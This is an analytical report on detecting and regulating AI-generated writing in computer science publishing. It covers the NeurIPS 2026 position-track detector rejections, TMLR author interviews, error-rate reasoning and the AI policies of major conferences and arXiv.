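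*AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that in May 2026 arXiv named leftover phrases and false references as clear evidence that authors hadn't checked a model's output. Some of the false references at NeurIPS contained similar remnants. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and had a note that the link was still "to be updated".

No one seems to have systematically counted leftover chatbot phrases in computer science papers. A count would give only a very low minimum, because a single proofreading should remove them. A leftover phrase also proves only that the author pasted in that passage, and the rest of the paper may be the author's own work.

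### Asking authors about their own papers

An author can remove every trace of this kind from a paper and still not understand it. Nihar Shah, a co-author of the research behind ICML's hidden instructions, is also an editor-in-chief of the volunteer-run journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). In August 2026, Shah informally picked ten submissions that were due for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk. Shah described the results in a 16 September post on the journal's blog, "Asking authors about their own papers", which 机器之心 reported on in detail.

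The invitation said that an editor wanted to understand the paper better before sending it to reviewers. One author withdrew the paper and another was too busy to talk. Eight agreed to a meeting, but one didn't turn up. Shah discussed seven papers with their authors, who included undergraduates, doctoral students, university teachers and independent researchers. Most of the papers had a single author.

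Shah first asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the paper's claimed results, then more detailed ones about particular expressions, theoretical results and choices in the experiments.

| Result of the invitation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Author answered everything | 1 |
| Author explained the main idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Author could not answer basic questions | 3 |
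| No meeting took place | 3 |

The three authors who failed the basic questions were each the sole author of their paper, so none could blame an absent co-author. Two seemed to have almost no understanding of their papers. The third couldn't find where the paper supported several of the main results in its abstract. After the meetings, two of the three authors sent written answers to the basic questions they had failed, and Pangram labelled both sets as 100% AI.

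The only author who understood their paper well enough to answer every question had still made a major error in it. Shah found the error, and the author accepted this. TMLR rejected all ten papers but allowed that author to submit a corrected version.

These meetings cannot be used to estimate a rate for TMLR, let alone for machine learning. Shah did not choose the papers at random and included none that were going to reviewers. By then TMLR was desk-rejecting about 53% of its submissions, so the sample leaves out the other 47%. It is also too small to give a reliable rate even for the rejected papers. If the seven had been a random sample, three failures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 82%. The three missing authors add uncertainty, since between three and six of the ten might have failed the basic questions.

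An author who fails such an interview couldn't explain the work that day, but may have relied on a model, paid someone to write the paper or been nervous. Passing doesn't show that the author wrote the paper, because someone can generate a paper and then study it well enough to answer questions. Interviews are therefore better at revealing authors who can't take responsibility for a paper than at measuring how much of it a model wrote. Shah considers it more important to know whether authors can take responsibility, and used a language model to help understand the submissions before the meetings.

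The conversations took 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, including preparation. In *greCAPTCHA* (2026), Shah and three colleagues propose a supervised exam meant to make the idea practical for more papers. Software generates questions from the paper and from a statement of what the author contributed. For example, the author may have to justify a design choice that the paper leaves unexplained, or say when the method would fail.

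机器之心 reports a trial in which 31 researchers each took the exam on their own paper and on an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen score from the own-paper exams would be higher than a randomly chosen score from the unfamiliar-paper exams about 90% of the time. One participant had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand but scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own. Scores on multiple-choice questions barely differed between own and unfamiliar papers, because participants could search the PDF for the answers.

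The exam can also fail genuine authors. Its lowest reported error rate was about 20%, so it might misjudge one genuine author in five. Some participants complained that the marking was too rigid or that the questions covered work their co-authors had done, and others worried that the exam would disadvantage slow typists and people with weaker English. The share of authors who fail is therefore not a reliable lower bound on misconduct, unlike the count of reviews with planted phrases.

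## Judging a single paper: the NeurIPS 2026 position paper case

Interviews take hours per paper, and hidden phrases catch only people who give a model the file. The organisers of the position paper track at NeurIPS 2026 used a detector instead. Relying mainly on its scores, they rejected 178 of 969 submissions and, for another 123, told authors to show that their use of AI had been within the rules. They published their thresholds, tests and reasons, so readers can use the case to work out what has to be true before a score justifies penalising a single paper.

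### The rule and the first scan

In its call for papers, NeurIPS (2026) describes position papers as arguing for a view about what should be done, whereas papers in its other tracks generally report advances already made. Authors in the position track could use models in their research, but people had to write most of the final text, and models could do only "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to disclose how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. If they broke that commitment, NeurIPS could disqualify every paper they had submitted to the track.

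The track's chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, describe the screening in their post for NeurIPS. They used Pangram 3.3.2, which splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A 6,000-word paper has about 20 windows, so 15 flags would give it a score of 75%. A score of 100% means that the software flagged every window, which doesn't prove that a model wrote every word.

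In the first scan, 273 papers, or 28.2%, scored 100%. The chairs compared this with other NeurIPS papers and with papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing:

| Papers | Score of at least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
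| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The FAccT papers from 2022 predate ChatGPT and resemble position papers in style, so they are a check on false positives. None of the 159 reached even 50%. This is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2%, and subtracting two points from 28.2% would barely change the estimate. The FAccT figures for 2025 are a poorer comparison because they cover accepted papers from a year earlier, while the NeurIPS figures for 2026 cover submissions.

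The datasets track's share of papers scoring at least 90% rose more than tenfold in a year, which suggests that authors in general were using models much more. But the position track had over four times as many such papers, even though its rule was stricter. Perhaps position papers are easier to generate because they can consist entirely of argument.

As a measurement of the track, all this is strong evidence. The chairs then had to decide what it justified doing to particular papers.

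### Smaller windows

A 300-word window may contain two paragraphs by the author and one by a model. If one generated paragraph were enough to flag the window, a paper with that mixture throughout would score 100% even though a model wrote only a third of it. The chairs therefore repeated the scan with windows of about 100 and about 50 words.

Smaller windows locate generated text more precisely but give the detector less to work with. To measure the loss, the chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers:

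| Window size | Average score | Papers scoring at least 70% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 100% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 91% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| About 50 words | 62% | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The drop at 50 words is surprising because Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram's performance largely held up on passages of under 50 words. Their audit of four detectors, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, predates GPT-5.5 and Pangram 3.3.2, which may explain the difference.

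After the chairs chose 100-word windows, the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%.

Lower sensitivity doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. If all the papers in the 42.7% had been like the ten from ChatGPT, seven in ten would have stayed above 90%, leaving about 30% of submissions instead of 12.7%. Ten papers are a small sample, but even if the true rate were 35%, about the lowest consistent with seven out of ten, 15% of submissions would have remained. Many of the papers that fell below 90% therefore probably mixed human and machine wording, or came from models and prompts that were harder to detect. Rejecting every paper above 90% in the first scan would have treated all of these as generated.

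### From scores to rejections

The final decisions combined the scores with facts about the authors:

| Decision | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Reject | At least 80% | An author had another desk rejection, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one above this score | 79 |
| Reject | At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 |
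| Ask for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

These scores must come from the 100-word windows, because the default windows would have put over 400 papers above 90%. With the smaller windows, about 123 papers scored at least 90%. The last row shows the same number of papers by coincidence. About 55 of the 178 rejected papers must have scored less than 90%, so they were rejected because of their authors' other submissions or declarations.

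Even with 100-word windows, the detector flagged at least half of the text in 62.3% of submissions, or about 605 papers. The chairs were cautious in one respect, since they took action against only 301 of these papers and let roughly 300 continue to review.

The further conditions are weaker evidence than they may look. An author with an unusual style, or one who runs every draft through the same editing prompt, is likely to repeat whatever caused a first false flag. If the false-flag rate were 1%, two false flags on such an author's papers would therefore be more likely than the 1 in 10,000 expected if flags were independent. For such an author, a second flag adds little evidence, and it adds even less about a co-author who had nothing to do with the other paper.

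The condition about declarations makes sense if a high score shows that the author lied, but an author who used no model and was falsely flagged would look exactly the same. That author would truthfully declare no AI use and, because of that answer, lose the paper at a score of 50%, while one who admitted to some copy-editing could score 79% and go on to review. The FAccT check suggests that such cases are rare, since no human paper reached 50% there with the default windows.

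### How many compliant papers

Suppose that 600 of the 969 submissions kept to the rule. The expected number of wrongful flags is 600 multiplied by the false positive rate for those papers:

| False positive rate | Expected wrongful flags | Chance of at least one | Share of the 178 rejections, if every wrongful flag led to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 11% | Less than 0.1% |
| 1% | 6 | Over 99% | 3% |
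| 5% | 30 | Practically certain | 17% |

Even the errors in the worst row would make little difference to an estimate of how common AI writing is. Removing 30 papers from the 178 lowers the rate from 18.4% to 15.3%, so a large minority of the track would still appear to have relied heavily on models. But the same errors would mean that 30 papers were wrongly rejected.

Research on unedited human writing supports the top row. The 0.02% comes from Nakajima and Mizuno, who ran Pangram 3.3.2, the version the chairs used, on 5,000 old abstracts and found that it flagged one. Epoch AI tested the same version on 495 human passages from blogs, fiction and scientific papers, and it flagged none. This would put the false positive rate below about 0.6% if the passages were independent, but each author contributed five. The chairs cite audits reporting a rate under 0.1%.

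Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first set a policy cap, the highest rate of false accusation it will tolerate, and then compare detectors by how much AI text they catch within that cap. Only Pangram met a strict cap of 0.5% without losing much of its ability to detect AI text. In the example, this cap would permit three wrongful flags. An advantage of the method is that someone must choose the cap in advance.

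Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts and Epoch's passages all predate ChatGPT, so no chatbot had edited them, whereas the NeurIPS rule allowed copy-editing. If 200 of the 600 authors used no model and 400 had one correct their English, the false positive rate for untouched writing applies only to the 200, and would produce 0.04 wrongful flags. A 5% rate among the other 400 would produce 20. The number of wrongful flags would then depend mostly on the rate for permitted editing. A rate of 5% is plausible, since Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled 5.5% of peer reviews as AI when a Qwen model had polished them.

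In *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), the computational linguist Emily Bender discusses what a tool's claimed accuracy means for interpreting its output on a single text. She wrote it after someone alleged that a prize-winning short story was machine-written. Accuracy is an average over a test collection, so it applies to a new paper only to the extent that the paper resembles that collection. A copy-edited position paper doesn't much resemble an unedited abstract from 2012.

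### What counts as copy-editing

The chairs did test editing. They picked ten of the 2022 FAccT papers that resembled position papers, took a random 100-word passage from each, and had GPT-5.5 process the passages in different ways. They sorted the uses of AI into three groups:

- Clearly permissible: proofreading and light copy-editing.
- Borderline: heavy copy-editing, reorganising an argument, translation, and drafts that a person and a model revised in turn.
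- Clearly impermissible: generating a passage from a one-sentence plan, changing the argument, writing a new passage, or writing one that a person then lightly edits.

Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible uses but none of the passages with permissible edits, even where the wording had changed substantially. In a further test, the chairs cut between 5% and 95% of the text from the end of passages and had GPT-5.5 complete them. Pangram never flagged a passage in which the model had supplied 20% or less of the text.

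Zero flags in ten passages is compatible with a false-flag rate of up to about 26% for any one kind of editing. A flag on one window would not have led to rejection, and if a quarter of a paper's windows drew false flags, its score would be about 25%, far below any of the thresholds. A paper could be wrongly rejected if false flags clustered in it, as they would if an author used the same model and instruction on every paragraph and the result happened to look generated. Ten passages from ten different papers cannot show how often that happens.

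Karr and colleagues found much higher flag rates for reworded abstracts, and it is easy to set their result against the chairs' as a contradiction. The two groups had asked for different kinds of editing:

| | NeurIPS chairs | Karr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ten 100-word passages from 2022 | 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 |
| Editing model | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Instruction | Correct only spelling, punctuation, grammar and citation format, or improve only local clarity and awkward phrasing | Make the abstract "sound better and more human-like", with at least some changes |
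| Passages flagged | None | 64% |

The chairs' instructions limited what the model could change, while those of Karr and colleagues did not. The two groups also used different versions of Pangram and different thresholds, but the threshold probably mattered little, because when Karr and colleagues raised theirs from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of reworded recent abstracts that Pangram flagged fell only from 85% to 80%. Karr and colleagues' request for light rewriting falls near the chairs' borderline group.

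Authors may not know where that border lies. Someone who reads that copy-editing is allowed and asks a chatbot to make each paragraph sound better may sincerely believe this follows the rule. Suppose the software flagged 64% of this author's windows. The paper would continue to review if the author had declared the editing, but the chairs would reject it if the author had declared "none". At 80%, the rate for recent abstracts, the author would have to supply evidence. The chairs acknowledge that the terms in their rule are "inherently ambiguous" and give this as a reason for setting high thresholds.

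Translation is a particularly awkward case. An author may write a whole argument in Korean and have a model translate it, so that the English wording is the model's even though the ideas and original wording are entirely the author's. The chairs count this as borderline, and the rule doesn't mention it.

The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports in *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* that *Nature* ran Pangram on an AI-polished article by Elena Vicario, the director of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers. Vicario had developed the ideas and written the first draft alone, used AI to polish the article during revision, and then had it edited by hand. An older version of Pangram scored it 100% AI, and Pangram 4 scored it 96%. In the NeurIPS track, a score like that would have meant rejection without an ordinary appeal if it held up with 100-word windows. One article can't establish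 an error rate, and "polish" can cover a great deal of rewriting, but the case shows that a text can score very high even when its author did the thinking and drafting.

*Nature* also found that the same passage could score differently on its own than within the full article. This weakens the chairs' tests somewhat, because the chairs edited isolated passages but screened whole papers.

The chairs' evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that proofreading alone is unlikely to produce a very high score. They needed to show that this holds for any editing that an author could reasonably consider copy-editing. Testing that would have required complete position papers, edited throughout by several models under the instructions that authors really use. FAccT papers and ten short extracts were a reasonable substitute in the time available, but they were weak grounds for rejecting 178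 papers.

Outsiders can't easily check Pangram's scores either. The detector is a commercial product, and authors can't inspect how it arrived at their scores. The company has also retired version 3.3.2, so anyone contesting a rejection now would have to use a different version.

### When a flag is enough

In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026), computer scientist Jessica Hullman asks when it makes sense to act on a flag. Hullman divides authors into three types. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing. Type B authors leave much of the ideas and the writing to a model. Type C authors have their own ideas but get a model to write them up.

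Let α be the chance that the detector flags a type A paper and β the chance that it flags a paper of type B or C. If p_A, p_B and p_C are the shares of the three types, the probability that a flagged paper comes from a type B author is

P(B | flag) = βp_B / (αp_A + βp_B + βp_C)

With α close to 0 and β close to 1, this is roughly p_B/(p_B + p_C), which barely depends on the detector's accuracy. It depends mainly on how many authors let a model do their thinking compared with how many only let it do their writing, and no detector can measure that.

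Hullman then weighs the two possible mistakes. If rejecting an acceptable paper costs c_FP and letting an unacceptable one through costs c_FN, rejection is worthwhile when

P(B | flag) > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a wrongful rejection is twice as bad, the flag must be right more than two-thirds of the time to justify rejection. Hullman supposes that 40% of authors are type A, 40% type B and 20% type C. The probability that the flag is right is then 0.40/0.60, exactly two-thirds, and the decision could go either way. If type C rises to 25% at the expense of type A, the probability falls to 62% and a flag alone no longer justifies rejection. A flag alone is also not enough if a wrongful rejection is three times as bad, because the required probability rises to 75%.

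This argument is about which papers deserve reviewers' time. The NeurIPS rule was stricter because it also excluded type C authors, however good their ideas. Rejecting them was correct under the rule, though it may have been a loss to the conference. The wrongly rejected authors were the type A authors who had stayed within the limits on editing.

Counting both B and C as violations adapts Hullman's formula to that question. With the same shares, and a detector that catches every violation and flags 5% of compliant papers, the probability that a flagged paper broke the rule is 0.60/0.62, or 97%. That is too low only if a conference considers a wrongful rejection more than about 30 times as bad as a missed violation. Many organisers would accept those odds for a desk rejection, which leaves the authors free to submit elsewhere, but they might want much better odds before telling a university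 that an author had lied.

Hullman also worries that screening rewards authors for avoiding dashes and certain turns of phrase, which lowers their scores without improving the research. Strict screening could even slow science down if letting models write up good ideas saves time and makes papers clearer. Hullman doubts that this harm is currently as large as the burden of reading many questionable generated papers, and so, with reservations, agrees more with the chairs than with their critics.

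### Who has to prove it

The chairs' own reasons are mainly about who has to do the checking. Generated prose can read smoothly and still depart from what the authors meant, which leaves reviewers to find the discrepancies. When the text is sound, it is unclear who deserves the credit. The chairs accept that an author could use a model responsibly and verify every line, but readers can't tell such an author from a careless one. Because so many papers appeared non-compliant, the chairs considered authors' declarations insufficient. They concluded that the research community should not have to do the work of making finer distinctions, and that authors who use AI extensively should keep records.

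On 2 June 2026 they gave the 123 authors in the middle group until 15 June to supply an online version of the paper with its editing history. The authors had to identify three points in that history:

- a version from before the use of AI, showing that they had already developed the substance
- a version from immediately after the largest AI edits
- the paper as submitted

They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result afterwards.

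A good editing history is much better evidence than a detector score because it bears on how the author produced the text. It can show that an argument developed over weeks, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, or that 3,000 finished words were pasted in at once. It isn't conclusive, since an author could retype generated text or compose a draft in another program and paste it in. But it can show whether the model changed the wording or supplied the content, which is the distinction that matters under the rule.

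Karr and colleagues likewise want any flag to be only one input alongside drafts, revision histories, declared AI use and the author's explanation. Pangram gives similar advice, according to Science and Technology Daily. The critics of detection and the company that sells it agree that a score should not decide a case alone, but a score alone did decide the cases of the 77 papers in the first row of the decision table.

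The timing is a more serious problem than the type of evidence. The call for papers had required a declaration about AI use, and the chairs describe the audit trail as a new approach they expect to become standard. Authors who knew about it beforehand could easily have kept a version history, but those who had used a program that saves only the latest version had 13 days to reconstruct one. The chairs did say they might consider "well-motivated equivalents".

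Authors who had used no AI had the best defence but were the least able to present it. Anyone who declared no AI use and whose paper scored at least 50% had no ordinary appeal. Even if they had been allowed one, the instructions would have asked for a version from just after the AI edits, which would not exist for a paper written without AI.

ICML's organisers, by comparison, checked their reviewers with planted phrases rather than a general detector, as Agarwal and colleagues report. The phrases were evidence that a reviewer had given the paper to a model. At the American Association for Cancer Research, which screens peer reviews with Pangram, a high score led staff to question one reviewer, whose admission of using AI settled the case.

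NeurIPS (2026) repeated the totals of 178 and 123 in its June newsletter but gave no results from the appeals, and it does not appear to have published any since. Those results would be valuable. If 41 of the 123 authors had produced convincing histories, for instance, at least a third of the papers that scored between 80% and 90% and raised no other suspicion would have been compliant.

The number of failed appeals would be harder to interpret, because authors could withdraw instead, and innocent people don't always contest an accusation. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. Several detectors flagged her writing sample. She told the prospective client she hadn't used AI, but didn't pursue the matter because the job was minor, and she has since changed her writing style. An author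 with a rejected position paper and another deadline approaching might also decide not to pursue an appeal.

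## Rules of conferences, preprint servers and publishers

The NeurIPS chairs were enforcing a limit on how authors wrote their papers, but a finished paper is poor evidence of how it was written. Some other rules are much easier to enforce because organisers don't need to know how the text was produced.

| Kind of rule | What organisers need to know | How they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whether a model helped, and with what | Mostly from the author |
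| Limit on use | What the model did and what the person did | From the author, from drafts or, less reliably, from a detector |
| Responsibility for errors | Whether the content is false | By checking the text |
| Closed category | What kind of paper it is | By reading the text |
| Sanction | Which people are responsible | From the list of authors, which may itself be false |

### What authors have to disclose

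ICLR had one of the broadest disclosure rules in 2026. Authors had to disclose any use of a language model, even to improve grammar, in both the paper and the submission form. Reviewers had to disclose their use too.

The rule for 2027 is narrower. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use, but authors must report only certain tasks, such as generating synthetic data, helping with a proof and translating. The policy recommends but does not require disclosing drafting, editing and coding. Read literally, it requires disclosure from an author who writes a paragraph in Korean and has a model translate it, but not from one who has the model draft the paragraph.

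The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which organises many of the field's conferences, has also relaxed its rule. ACM (2023) let authors include generated content if they fully disclosed it, and exempted grammar checkers and translation software. *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post by a co-chair of ACM's 2027 conference on recommender systems, describes the new rule. Authors no longer have to disclose AI help with writing, but they must still describe any use of AI in the research itself, such as in coding or analysis. Every author is responsible for the whole paper.

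The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), another large publisher in computing, still requires disclosure of generated text. Under IEEE's *Submission and Peer Review Policies*, authors must name the system in the acknowledgments, identify the sections with generated content and briefly explain how far they relied on it. IEEE recommends disclosing help with editing and grammar but doesn't require it. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Policy on Using Large Language Models (LLMs)* is stricter and forbids any section that a model produced entirely.

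The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language processing. The 2024 version of its ethics policy makes authors responsible for all content and doesn't let them list a model as an author. If a model generated text about well-known ideas, they must say where and check it. ACL has been more lenient about using a model to polish text, which it compared in 2023 to using a spell checker. Authors also complete a checklist on responsible research. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that readers would see the answers alongside accepted papers.

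### ICLR's enforcement

The second part of ICLR's 2026 rule made authors and reviewers responsible for false content, such as an invented reference, whether or not a model had produced it. To enforce this part, organisers don't need to know whether a model wrote the text.

In November 2025, after complaints about generated papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers that made extensive use of language models without disclosing it. Organisers used detectors to find papers that might contain a lot of generated text, and area chairs then examined them. The conference would reject a paper only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews containing such errors could have their own submissions rejected.

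Authors had to disclose any use of language models, but the announced penalty applied only to extensive use. Chairs also looked more for evidence of errors than for evidence of undisclosed use, so an author who secretly generated an accurate paper was unlikely to be penalized. ICLR's total of 779 desk rejections covers all reasons, so it doesn't show how many were for failing to disclose.

This was still safer than rejecting papers based on their detector scores. A false flag took up some of an area chair's time, but it only led to rejection if the chair also found a serious error. However, a bad reference is more likely to be caught in a flagged paper than in an unflagged one, which is unfair.

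ICML 2026 could reject every paper by anyone listed as an author on a submission it judged to be low-quality AI-generated content, according to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues. The same penalty applied to authors who split one piece of work into many similar papers. Group leaders could lose all their papers even if they knew nothing of the abuse. This gives them a strong reason to check their students' work, but it also punishes people who broke no rule on AI use themselves.

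### ICML's two policies for reviewers

Conferences differ on how much reviewers may use language models. Kim and colleagues compared the rules of several venues and found that some, such as the computer vision conference CVPR, banned models entirely in 2026. ACM conferences let reviewers use a model to improve their language but not share the paper with it. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, also forbids reviewers to submit papers to a model.

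ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned it, and Policy B allowed reviewers to use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews. Even under Policy B, they could not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or questions for the authors. Authors could require Policy A for their paper only if they were willing to follow it themselves when reviewing.

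The organisers chose this arrangement because reviewers were divided. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, describe two surveys of past reviewers, with 150 and 74 responses. About 40% of respondents said that, as reviewers, they strongly preferred a ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. Reviewers' actual choices were less polarised, with half accepting either policy, 34% preferring Policy B and 16% preferring Policy A. Only about one in seven people answered each survey, so people with strong opinions may have been overrepresented.

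Policy B is harder to enforce than Policy A. A planted phrase can show that a reviewer gave the paper to a model, and a detector may flag a review that a model only polished, but Policy B allowed both uses. Agarwal and colleagues admitted they could not realistically enforce some parts of the policy, such as the requirement to use services that don't train on submitted papers.

In the survey after the conference, 36.5% of Policy B reviewers reported at least one forbidden use, compared with 22.5% of Policy A reviewers. The most common forbidden use under Policy B was brainstorming feedback or questions. Many of those who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use blamed their workload or uncertainty about which uses were allowed.

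### A difference of 0.002 points

Kim and colleagues used ICML's random assignments to test whether the choice of policy affected scores. For reviews of the same paper, they found an average difference of 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. This result comes from 940 of the conference's 24,661 submissions. Each of the 940 had at least one review from someone randomly assigned to Policy A and one from someone randomly assigned to Policy B.

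In a second, much larger experiment, the organisers moved 1,686 randomly chosen papers from Policy B to Policy A and left 15,191 under Policy B. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. But Policy A reviewers could also review papers under Policy B, and they seem to have written roughly two in five of those papers' reviews. This made the two groups more alike than if each had been reviewed under only one policy.

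Both experiments measured the effect of assigning a policy, which is not the same as the effect of using a model. Let u_A and u_B be the shares of reviews written with a model's help under each policy, and let d be the average change in score that such help causes. If the policy affects scores only through model use, and d is the same under both policies, then

effect of policy = (u_B − u_A) × d

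If reviewers ignored the policies, u_A and u_B would be equal and the effect of policy would be zero, however much models changed the scores.

Reviewers did not ignore the policies completely, but estimates of the difference vary widely. Dividing the confidence interval by each estimate gives a range for d:

| Measure of model use | Policy A | Policy B | Possible effect of use on a score |
|---|---|---|---|
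| Reviewers' answers to the survey | 22.5% | 91.5% | −0.10 to 0.10 points |
| Pangram's AI-generated or mixed labels | 51.8% | 64.6% | −0.52 to 0.55 points |

Using a model changed the average score very little if the survey is right, but could have changed it by half a point if Pangram is right. That is a large change, since the standard deviation of papers' average scores is about 0.7. The ranges are rough because they don't account for uncertainty in the rates of use. The survey also includes reviewers who had chosen their policy. The two rows measure different things, since a reviewer who has a model explain a theorem may leave no trace of it in the review.

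An average effect near zero could also result from models making some reviewers kinder and others harsher. Equal scores do not mean that the reviews were equally good. In the larger experiment, area chairs rated reviews of Policy B papers 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Those reviews were about 7% longer, and adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. In the comparison of reviews of the same paper, the ratings did not differ noticeably.

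The experiments are therefore good evidence that switching between these two policies barely changes average scores at the level of compliance ICML had. They don't show that models have no influence on reviewers, or that a conference could safely let models write whole reviews, which neither policy allowed.

We would learn more from a study that observed what reviewers did. NeurIPS 2026 is running an experiment in which volunteers review papers without a language model, with open-ended help from one, or with structured help from one. Kim and colleagues note that a tool provided by the conference could record reviewers' prompts and the model's answers, although reviewers might still use other tools.

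### arXiv's closed category and one-year bans

Since October 2025, arXiv has considered computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, according to its notice *Attention Authors* (2025). 404 Media reported that arXiv complained of receiving large numbers of low-effort papers, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies".

Moderators can apply this rule without knowing how the paper was written, because they only have to recognise its type and see proof of acceptance. But the rule affects honest authors just as much. Elazar and Antoniak estimate, using Pangram, that more than half of the computer science review papers posted in 2025 were not generated, and that most generated papers were of other kinds. Researchers who write a careful survey on a fast-moving subject may now have to wait months to post it.

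arXiv's later sanction covers every kind of paper. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors if there was "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference, that they had not checked a model's output. Dietterich argued that readers can't trust anything in such a paper, as Research Information reported. Authors may still use models to draft and edit, as The Next Web points out. The offence is failing to check the result.

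According to Analytics Insight, an arXiv moderator flags the paper, a section chair confirms the evidence, and the author can appeal. Dietterich said that after a ban, authors would need peer-reviewed acceptance for anything they submitted. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that only some authors will face that requirement, depending on why arXiv suspended them, and that it will typically end after three accepted papers.

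arXiv must also decide whom to ban. It usually holds all co-authors responsible, but only if they agreed to be listed. Sigurðsson said that people had sometimes added an entire research collaboration to a paper without telling its members. If a member of a team of thousands posted an offending paper, arXiv would rely on the team to identify that person rather than suspend everyone.

Integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimated that 79% of false references submitted to arXiv had passed moderation, which supports that doubt. Sigurðsson added that detection tools soon become outdated as models change and users adapt. The high standard of evidence protects authors from accusations based on style, but it also lets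 anyone who generates a whole paper and then checks the references avoid the ban.

### The gap between disclosed and estimated use

Gray found 1,551 disclosures. If models helped with 10% of journal articles in 2024, slightly less than Gray estimated from vocabulary, there were about 170 assisted articles for each disclosure. The estimate and the disclosure count come from different databases, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

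Liang's group found disclosures in two of 200 computer science papers from February 2024, or 1%. That result is compatible with a true disclosure rate between about 0.1% and 3.6%, far below the group's estimate of 17.5% for sentences in abstracts that month. HKUST Library compares the 1% with a figure of 22%, which it describes as a share of papers, but that figure is a share of sentences and is for September 2024.

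Neither gap is an estimate of how many authors concealed their use. Suppose that a word-based method estimates that models helped with 200 of 1,000 papers, and that only ten papers have a visible disclosure. The other 190 might break down like this:

| Reason for the missing disclosure | Papers |
|---|---|
| The estimate was too high, and no model helped | 20 |
| The venue exempts editing | 110 |
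| The author disclosed the use in a form that readers cannot see | 25 |
| The author misunderstood the rule | 15 |
| The author concealed the use | 20 |

These numbers are invented, and a real estimate could also be too low. But misunderstandings are easy to explain because official pages conflict. IEEE tells reviewers not to put manuscripts into public AI platforms, while the IEEE Photonics Society's *What's New in IEEE Publications* forbids putting them into public or private systems. In June 2026, ACM RESPECT's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, for a conference on participation in computing, still quoted the disclosure rule that ACM had replaced.

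Some evidence also suggests concealment. Gray cites a 2025 survey by Springer Nature in which researchers had not disclosed about half of their model use, and doctoral students and early-career researchers had not disclosed more than three-quarters of theirs. Some of that use was probably exempt from disclosure, so the kinds of use that authors disclose are better evidence. In a small sample of disclosures, about 80% were for proofreading and editing and only 3.5% were for generating text. Drafting was therefore less than a twentieth as common as editing in the disclosures, but more than a quarter as common in the Springer Nature survey.

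Exemptions can't easily explain this difference, because publishers usually exempt editing from disclosure but require authors to disclose generation. Gray concludes that authors under-report the more controversial use. The two sets of figures cover different people, so they don't show how many authors under-reported it.

A rule change can also widen the gap. ACM no longer requires authors to disclose writing help, so they may stop mentioning it, and disclosures could fall even if authors are no less honest than before.

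### Strict limits or quality alone

The main argument for strict limits is that models make papers less work to write but not to review. In *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right*, a conference co-chair reports that the post took about an hour instead of a full day or more because a model wrote most of it. Using the model saved readers no time. Sigurðsson says the growing number of arXiv submissions that need closer inspection puts a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators.

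A second argument is that authors who leave the writing to a model may not understand the result well enough to take responsibility for it, like the three in Shah's interviews who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. Some respondents to the ICML survey also argued for a complete ban, saying that any permitted use encourages reviewers to leave the whole review to a model.

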